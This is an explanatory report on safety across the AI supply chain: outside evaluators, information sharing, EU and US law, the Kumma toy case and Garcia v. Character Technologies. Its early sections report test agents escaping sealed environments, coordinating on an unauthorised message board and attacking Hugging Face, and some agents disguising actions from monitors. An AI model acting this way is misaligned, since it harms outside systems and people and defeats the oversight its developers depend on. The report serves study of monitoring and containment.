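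The problem had also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the relevant developers in late July, but the four companies announced their incidents separately over seven weeks. The incidents were largely one problem at one supplier, though readers could easily have taken them for four independent failures. A developer that hires an outside evaluator gets a second opinion, but if its competitors hire the same evaluator, one mistake can affect them all.

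The accounts differ on how widespread the problem was. Irregular, which has given no total, traces it to a single test scenario in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count later rose to four evaluations, all from the same partner.

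Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Evaluators must now verify before each test that the environment is sealed, unless the test needs internet access. They must also monitor each run live and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access, so that the instruction still makes sense if the configuration is wrong. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers and to check for clashes with real names before every run.

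### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident had a different cause, and SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against conflating the two. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the test environment itself. It intended its agents to work offline and separately, but both restrictions depended on the same internal service for software packages, and the agents got around both.

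*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading soon took part. Many were copies of the same model reading the same messages, so their individual judgements provided much less protection than 533 independent ones would have.

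According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers and without its monitors of agents' written reasoning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders of the security response didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the service, and testing resumed.

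Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI connected its models to the attack the next day. The last effective layer therefore belonged to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

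OpenAI's later analysis suggests that the missing safeguards would have helped a great deal. In its repeat of the test, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made these estimates after it knew what to look for, and partly with a newer monitoring system. Wijk and colleagues didn't check them because OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope.

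Their report does support using more than one kind of monitor. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. This could have fooled a monitor that read only the recorded actions. The agents didn't seem inclined to alter the record of their reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had better evidence.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule will stop some harmless work, but it also makes it harder to dismiss a warning on the assumption that another safeguard will prevent harm.

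The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, has had similar trouble. It deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and in a few runs they used it to act against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its work by October.

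Later that month, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to prepare ways to stop the agents quickly.

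## What must the parties tell one another, before release and after a failure?

Asking about internet access before the tests might have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Companies that make an ordinary AI product together also depend on each other's information. The tutor company can't see how Anthropic trained the model, and Anthropic can't see what pupils ask it, so each may know something that would explain a fault the other has found.

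### What a builder needs from the developer

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, goes through the duties of companies that make high-risk AI systems in the EU and works out what their suppliers may need to tell them. The tutor company could use much the same information, whether or not the law entitles it to ask:

| Information | Use to the tutor company |
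|---|---|
| Test results, how far they vary between settings, and how the developer measured them | Judging whether the model suits pupils and what to test first |
| Known weaknesses and what triggers them | Writing the system prompt and choosing filters |
| Safeguards already in place, and the risks they address | Finding gaps, such as a self-harm fix that exists only in the developer's own app |
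| Whether the developer or cloud host keeps logs, and who can get them | Tracing a bad reply to the layer that failed |
| Notice of updates, repairs and newly found risks | Retesting before pupils use the new version |

The variation can matter more than the average. If a model handles 99% of English messages well but only 80% of Arabic ones, it will score about 98% on a test where 5% of the messages are Arabic. At a school where half the messages are in Arabic, the model would handle only about 90% well.

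The builder can request most of this when it needs it. But it can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of, so Schnurr wants suppliers to announce changes without being asked. To do that, a supplier has to keep a working contact at every company that builds on its model.

Logs are harder to get, because a builder that reaches a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's records. The builder can find a bad reply in its own logs of what it sent and received, but may not be able to tell from them why the supplier's safeguards let the reply through.

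### What must travel back

The developer needs to hear about incidents, patterns of misuse and faults that appear only in use. Suppose the tutor fails to recognise a slang term for self-harm. Anthropic would need the whole conversation, the model version, the system prompt and the filter settings, because a screenshot of the last reply wouldn't help much. The tutor company could first repeat the conversation with its own filter off and a plain system prompt, to see whether the model makes the mistake by itself. It should also replace the pupil's details with invented ones and check that the fault still occurs.

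A builder can spot misuse that no single user's messages would reveal. If the same odd wording arrives from forty accounts at different schools in a week, pupils are probably sharing a jailbreak. Unnecessary refusals are also worth reporting, such as when a classifier keeps blocking homework about viruses.

Schnurr also wants suppliers to pass on incidents from other products that use the same component. If a rival tutor had already run into the slang problem, Anthropic could warn every builder of children's products. Schnurr suggests the industry set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done, since existing AI databases rely largely on reports from users. Builders may still hesitate to report incidents, because a report might show that they broke the developer's rules, in which case the developer can cut off their access.

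### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them. The documentation must help those companies understand what the model can and can't do, and meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts and information about its training data. The list doesn't expressly include safety test results, so a developer could supply every item on it without telling the tutor company how the model responds to a child who mentions self-harm.

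Article 25(4) goes further, but only for high-risk systems, such as a version of the tutor that marked pupils' exams. The maker of such a system and each outside supplier must agree in writing on what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The help must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the maker to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Schnurr suggests starting with the documentation form that accompanies Article 53 and adding whatever a particular high-risk duty requires.

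The agreement may matter most after something goes wrong. The maker must report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it, but the Act's article on incidents doesn't oblige suppliers to help. According to Schnurr, any duty to help must come from Article 25(4). If the exam marker began wrongly failing pupils with dyslexia and the agreement didn't mention investigations, the maker might have to argue with the supplier about records while the pupils waited for corrected grades.

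These duties aren't in force yet. National Law Review reports that amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Which suppliers the duty covers

Schnurr describes three kinds of supply chain in which the scope of Article 25(4) is unclear. In the first, a company builds a high-risk product on a general system such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses another company's model. The product's maker has a contract with Microsoft but may have none with the model's developer.

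In the second, the maker rents a model from a cloud host, fine-tunes it on bought data and connects it to documents that may change continually. An exam-marking system on Bedrock might be made this way. In the third, an agent coordinates several models and calls outside services, such as search engines, while it runs. A search company might never learn that its results were used in a high-risk system, so it could hardly have signed an agreement about it.

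Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the maker and its suppliers. Suppose the maker has three direct suppliers, each of which relies on four others. If all of them count as suppliers, the maker needs 15 agreements, 12 of them with companies it may not be able to identify. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the maker signs with its three direct suppliers and each of those gets what it needs from its own suppliers.

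The drawback is that any company in the chain can delay or lose a message. Article 25(4) hardly covers exchanges between suppliers further up the chain, so those exchanges depend on the suppliers' private contracts. If the contract between AWS and Anthropic didn't provide for questions from the tutor company, AWS might not pass them on to Anthropic.

Schnurr would limit the duty in other ways as well:

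- It would apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.
- A supplier could rule out high-risk uses in its terms, unless it had such a contract and its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and accepted it.
- The maker could request only what it needs to meet a specific legal duty. It could ask for more about a component that strongly affects the product's risks.

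He wants the EU's AI Office to explain these limits with real examples, and he wants contracts to set out what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the series that includes the paper. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published it, says the companies bear no responsibility for the contents and the views are Schnurr's own. Even so, narrower duties would suit Microsoft, which sells models and cloud services to builders. The case for a chain is convincing whoever paid for the work, because a maker can't sign agreements with companies it can't identify. The opt-out deserves more suspicion, because a developer could forbid high-risk uses in its terms and a small builder would have little power to negotiate an exception. Schnurr himself warns that unequal bargaining power may prevent good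 agreements, and that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident.

### Trade secrets

Suppliers worry that sharing information will expose their trade secrets, which the Act says the duty to share shouldn't compromise. Schnurr proposes that how suppliers share information should depend on how sensitive it is. A supplier would publish general facts, such as a model's purpose, and state which version they describe. It would share performance figures and test procedures privately, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, could go to a regulator or a trusted private body that checks it for the product's maker.

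Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide a separate legal basis for this last option. The parties could bring in a private body by contract, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the maker would change whom the supplier owes it to. Schnurr thinks this would need official guidance.

Confidential checking also works better for some faults than for others. A regulator can confirm that a developer has repaired a security hole without telling every builder how to exploit it. But if only the regulator knew which phrases get past the model's self-harm training, the tutor company couldn't add them to its filter.

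### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download. A builder that downloads one may have nobody to ask about it, so it depends heavily on the written documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The survey covered each model's licence, any acceptable-use policy, and the model card, which is the page that describes the model.

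| Document | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 75.2% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 21.2% |

The third figure probably makes developers' safety reporting look better than it is, because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words related to safety, and a card can contain such a word without reporting any tests. Many cards warn in general terms that the model may produce harmful content, but don't describe how anyone tested it, what failures they saw or which attacks made it less safe. A model's popularity was also a poor predictor of how often its card mentioned safety, since the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

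Cards also rarely disclose in a standard way whether a developer trained its model on another model's outputs, so a builder might be unable to tell that its model and its downloaded filter both learned from the same older model.

Sometimes a model's licence and its use policy conflict. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Most of the models come with Apache 2.0, a software licence that grants broad rights to use and change them. Chae and colleagues argue that such licences leave little legal room to forbid particular uses. A builder could also follow the licence without learning that the policy exists.

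They propose three remedies. A standard safety card would list the models a model was derived from, the source of its safety training and its results in realistic tests. Developers would also adopt standard use policies, and would make those policies binding through the licences for open-weight models.

The safety card would be the most useful of these to a builder. Binding licences might achieve less because, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge, developers of open-weight models often can't see who uses them or how. Their survey shows that documentation is patchy, but it doesn't measure whether products built on well-documented models are safer.

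### When the developer replaces or retires a model

The developer may retire the model a builder tested, and the product then stops working unless the builder has switched to another. If the builder asked the API for the latest version instead of a fixed one, the model can also change overnight, even though the builder's code hasn't.

Article 25(4) doesn't specify how much notice a supplier must give, so the tutor company should try to negotiate a notice period in its contract long enough for the retesting that England's school standards expect.

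The company should compare the two models one conversation at a time. Suppose it reruns 1,000 saved conversations, and the old model fails on 20 while the new one fails on 15. If both models fail on only 5 of these conversations, the new one has fixed 15 failures and introduced 10.

Even the apparent improvement could be luck. If each of those 25 differences were equally likely to favour either model, the new one would still do at least this well about 21% of the time. Someone should read the 10 new failures before the switch, because one bad reply about self-harm could matter more than 15 corrected algebra answers.

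The rest of the application needs retesting too. A system prompt that worked with the old model may have less effect on the new one, and stricter built-in classifiers may block questions that used to pass. Data-retention terms on Bedrock differ between models, so schools would need to know about a switch in advance.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a company in Singapore. In November 2025, a consumer group found that the bear would discuss sex at length with a user it was supposed to treat as a child.

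*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys but could fully test only three. One of the toys, a bear called Kumma, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a website. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the bear's protections weakened as a conversation went on. AFP reports that some of the conversations lasted up to an hour.

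PIRG had asked OpenAI about toys before publishing the report. OpenAI said that its rules require builders to keep minors safe, that it gives builders some tools to detect harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. PIRG couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use those tools or did use them. OpenAI also said that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models, which is hard to reconcile with the models being in toys for young children.

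OpenAI suspended FoloToy after the report appeared, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) confirms. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer that uses its API. But its monitoring had either missed the conversations or not led to a suspension before outsiders published their findings.

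Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear's advice on where to find knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model made by another developer, Mistral. OpenAI's suspension couldn't correct those answers. Since models from both developers gave replies unsuitable for a child through the same toy, FoloToy's own safeguards were probably a large part of the problem.

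FoloToy first promised that outside experts would help verify its safety features. It then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit, according to Futurism. FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what the company, quoted by Futurism, called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules.

It is less clear which model the repaired bear used. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and thought the overhaul was mostly a replacement of GPT-4o. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access. But AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reports that Kumma ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The two accounts may describe different dates or settings.

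FoloToy says it tested the changes itself. The accounts of Kumma's return don't show whether the promised outside experts checked the changes, or whether anyone repeated PIRG's long conversations with the new version. If the model had changed, PIRG's results no longer described the toy on sale, and parents needed a new test to know whether it was safer.

Suspending FoloToy also did nothing about other toys. At least three of the four toys PIRG bought seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology. One maker named OpenAI only in the small print about children's data, and another didn't name its toy's model on the packaging or the product page. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations, experts and family members asked toy makers to publish their answers to a Senate inquiry, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026).

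PIRG later examined what developers ask a new customer. Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A builder can lie, but a developer that doesn't ask will find it harder to know which customers to warn about a weakness in its child-safety training.

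### Flaw reports and protection for testers

PIRG could test Kumma by buying one, but researchers who probe a model through its API may be breaking the developer's terms, and so risk losing their accounts or facing legal claims. Many researchers have therefore asked for "safe harbours", which are legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith.

They also need to know whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this problem. A flaw in a model offered through an API affects the developer and every company that uses the API, but there was no settled rule on which of them a researcher should inform.

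Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It includes fuller model cards, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for judging them, and a scope that adapts as people find new uses for AI.

Under such a scheme, PIRG might have reported privately to FoloToy, OpenAI and Mistral. Each would have tried to reproduce the fault, and a coordinator could have warned other toy makers before PIRG published. But families would have gone on buying the bear in the meantime. Simple, persistent questions were enough to produce the worst replies, so secrecy would have protected few children, and PIRG had good reason to publish. Delay makes more sense for a complicated jailbreak that few people know about and that works on hundreds of products.

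Existing laws that protect security testing might not cover a case like Kumma, because a toy bear can discuss fetishes with a child without having been hacked. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the workshop that these laws need to explicitly include other AI faults, such as discrimination and harmful outputs.

Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear way to tell which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in what fields. A safe harbour for anyone who claims to be a tester could also protect attackers, like the group that told Claude it was doing legitimate security work. Protection could instead depend on what testers do, such as whether they avoid other people's data and promptly report what they find.

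Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. HackerOne runs programmes for reporting flaws, and its policy chief, Ilona Cohen, said they had helped reduce participants' legal risks. GitHub's bounties for Copilot cover some security faults. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with embedded evaluators protect only the organisations the two companies invite.

A teacher who finds a fault in the homework tutor has no such agreement. The tutor company could publish an address for reports and promise not to block or sue people who test the product carefully. It would also have to report faults in the model to AWS and Anthropic, since the teacher probably won't know which company made the part that failed.

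## Who is legally responsible when a layer fails?

A family whose child came to harm after using the homework tutor might not know which company's part had failed either. Two kinds of law could help them. Regulation gives companies duties in advance, and an authority can penalise a company that neglects them even if nobody gets hurt. Liability law lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards. A company can comply with regulation and still lose a liability case.

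### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives most of its duties to providers, which put an AI model or system on the market under their own name. It gives fewer to deployers, which use a system under their own authority. If a Spanish school buys the homework tutor, the school is a deployer. Anthropic is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the tutor company is the provider of the system built on it, even though the company trained nothing.

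These roles can change when a system is high-risk, the Act's term for the uses it regulates most strictly. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an online edition of the amended text, lists three events that turn a reseller, deployer or other company into the provider:

| Event | Example | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one's own name on a high-risk system already on the market | A publisher sells another company's exam marker under its own brand | The publisher |
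| Substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk | An exam board retrains a marker of short answers to grade essays | The exam board |
| Changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | A school uses an explaining tutor to decide pupils' grades | The school |

A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it when assessing the system and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. In the rebranding case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

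The last case is the most likely to surprise someone. A school that began copying the tutor's comments into its grade book could take on a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of the system, which few schools could carry out.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help expressly includes adequate technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the tutor's manual could therefore leave the school without this help. That is hard on the school, but without the exception a small builder would have to support uses it never intended.

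The same sentence may not stop the tutor company from counting as the provider of a high-risk system itself. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on 19 May 2026. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators may infer a system's intended use from promotional and technical material, and that a contractual ban on high-risk uses isn't enough if that material suggests otherwise. If the tutor's website showed a teacher accepting the marks it proposed, a ban on grading in the small print would give the company little protection.

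Different rules apply to AI inside products such as toys. The toy maker is the provider if the AI is a safety component, if EU law requires an outside safety assessment of the toy, and if the maker sells the toy under its own name. Under the draft guidelines, a component can qualify if its failure would endanger safety, even if safety isn't its purpose. Their example is software that controls how fast a lift's doors close. It is harder to say whether the model in a talking bear like Kumma would qualify, since the danger comes from what the bear tells a child.

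### A tutor that explains and a tutor that grades

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education. The education uses include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used only to guide a pupil's further learning. A tutor that grades pupils' work for a school is therefore high-risk unless an exception applies.

An AI tutor that only explains photosynthesis doesn't fall into the high-risk category. But many tutors also judge a pupil's answer and use that judgment to choose the next exercise, which looks much like steering the pupil's learning. A company that added this feature to an explaining tutor might move it into that category, even if the tutor never showed anyone a grade.

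An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A tool that only put scanned exam papers in order might qualify. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception may be narrower than many providers expect and that it comes with its own duties. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a grading tutor that built up a picture of each pupil's abilities would probably not qualify.

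Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside products. The grading tutor is a stand-alone system, so a pupil whom it marks wrongly in spring 2027 will have to rely on other law, such as data protection.

The explaining tutor's provider already has some duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) says the notice must come no later than the first interaction, and that a line in the website's footer probably won't be enough. Providers must also give AI-generated text a machine-readable mark. For systems on the market before August, that duty starts on 2 December 2026, according to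 The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. These duties might help an older pupil to doubt the tutor's answers, but they don't make the answers safer.

Companies still need guidance on who becomes a provider in harder cases. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Until the final guidelines appear, the exam board in the table has to decide for itself whether its retraining makes it a provider.

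### When fine-tuning makes a builder a model provider

A builder that fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a test based on computing power. A builder normally becomes a model provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

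Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations. The tutor company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) from school lessons. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the company uses:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about 170,000 times that amount. If a builder doesn't know how much computation the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A builder that crosses the threshold has a model provider's duties only for its modification.

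In practice, the test excludes almost every builder. This spares small companies much paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. A company could weaken a model's refusal training with a few badly chosen examples and stay far below the threshold. It would still be the tutor's provider, so it couldn't blame the developer for a weakness it had introduced. But the Act would require little testing of the change unless the tutor was high-risk.

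### External evaluation in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under the Act, and most leading developers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet them. The Code's safety chapter calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the signatory's own tests.

A signatory need not use outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

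Both exceptions are understandable, since few organisations can test for bioweapons risks and many releases are minor updates. But the signatory makes the first judgement of whether a model is similarly safe. A developer can easily reason from one model to the next, as Anthropic did when it argued that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. After several such steps, a model could be quite different from the last one an outsider tested.

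The Code also covers responsibility within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a sensible response to Brown's finding that practitioners thought dealing with harms was the job of someone outside their team, but it applies only to model developers, and no similar commitment exists for the tutor company.

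### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

These duties don't entitle an injured child to compensation for medical treatment, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, might. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including cloud software, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for, so an AI tutor for twelve-year-olds has to meet a higher standard than a chatbot for chemists.

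Suppose the tutor tells a pupil to mix bleach and vinegar, and the fumes damage her lungs. Her family could claim against the tutor company as the product's manufacturer. They could also claim against Anthropic, as the maker of a component, if Anthropic had agreed to the model's use in the tutor and a defect in the model made the tutor defective. If both companies are liable, the family can recover full compensation from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves.

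Anthropic would have a defence if the defect came from the tutor's design, for example if the tutor company had instructed the model to leave out warnings. Evidence of what each layer did would therefore be useful to both companies. The family could claim from the tutor company without first settling where the defect came from. This is the directive's main advantage for people harmed by products with many suppliers.

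The family would need evidence too. If they show that their claim is plausible, perhaps with a saved conversation and a medical report, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely.

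AWS keeps no messages for some models on Bedrock, so the tutor company's own logs may be the only complete record available to disclose. Deleting them early could hurt the company's defence, even if it may seem safer, because the company would also lose evidence that its filter had worked or that the pupil had typed something different.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data, but not every loss that a faulty AI product can cause:

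- A pupil who fails a course because of a wrong grade has no claim for the grade itself.
- Jason Lemkin couldn't have used these rules to claim for his deleted database, because they exclude data used for professional purposes.
- If a flaw in the dentists' booking site exposed patients' invoices, the breach of privacy wouldn't be enough on its own.

For most failures of a coding assistant, then, the customer has to rely on its contract or on other law.

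Because this is a directive, families will sue under national laws, which member states must put in place by 9 December 2026. States have little room to depart from the common rules, but they may, for example, keep different rules on whether manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Developers often learn of an AI model's weaknesses only after release, so the same injury could lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

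### Audit laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on the largest model developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires annual independent audits, which the other two do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws a national standard in practice, because they are otherwise very similar and developers will offer the same models in all three states and elsewhere.

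The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, need an audit. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

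The auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law's main section, whose requirements include publishing a plan for catastrophic risks and following it. In the report, the auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the method, list everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

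Auditors can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe the redactions and justify them as far as secrecy allows, so readers can tell what kind of evidence is missing.

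Under the Illinois law, each developer writes its own plan, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. A company with a modest plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The law requires each plan to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, but it lets the developer set the thresholds. It also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which, as Cotra pointed out, AI evaluators don't yet have.

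The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine might cost no more than the audit. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger incentive to comply.

The law also protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't list auditors, so an employee who wanted to tell the auditor about an ignored warning would have to rely on other whistleblower law or go to the state first. That seems a mistake, since employees may know things that aren't in any document.

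#### What an audit is worth in court

A clean audit does not give a developer immunity under the Illinois law. The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws unchanged, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation of the Act itself. In a private lawsuit, a published audit showing that the developer had ignored a known weakness would help the injured person, while a clean one might help the developer show that it had taken care.

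Two California bills took other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given model developers and application builders a defence against some claims for injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their model or application. Such a defence would make companies much keener to seek certification, but they would also prefer the most lenient certifier, and people injured by a product that should not have been certified would bear the loss. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would require auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

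#### Whether these laws reach builders

SB 315 barely applies to the homework tutor. It concerns catastrophes, defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so harm to a single child is outside its scope, whichever layer failed. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

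The wording could nevertheless cover some builders that fine-tune very large models. The law counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On one reading, a small company that fine-tuned a model already above the threshold would become a frontier developer, and would have to publish basic facts about the new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. On another reading, only a company that had itself used that much computing power would count. The main fines apply only to large developers, so the uncertainty poses little risk to a small builder.

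From January 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements with the state. The requirement applies only to them, but the penalty clause is also loosely worded and sets fines of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current statement. A court would probably read the two provisions together and not fine cloud hosts or application builders.

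### The claim against Google in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Because so little legislation covers builders and their suppliers, American courts have had to apply older law. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia also sued Google, which didn't sell the app. She alleged that Character Technologies' founders had developed the underlying technology while they worked at Google, and that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

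American law usually protects the maker of a sound component that someone else puts into a defective product. The maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's claims that Google was liable as a component maker and had aided and abetted Character Technologies to go ahead. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations.

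This was a preliminary ruling, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but it shows that a supplier can't count on early dismissal merely because another company's name is on the app.

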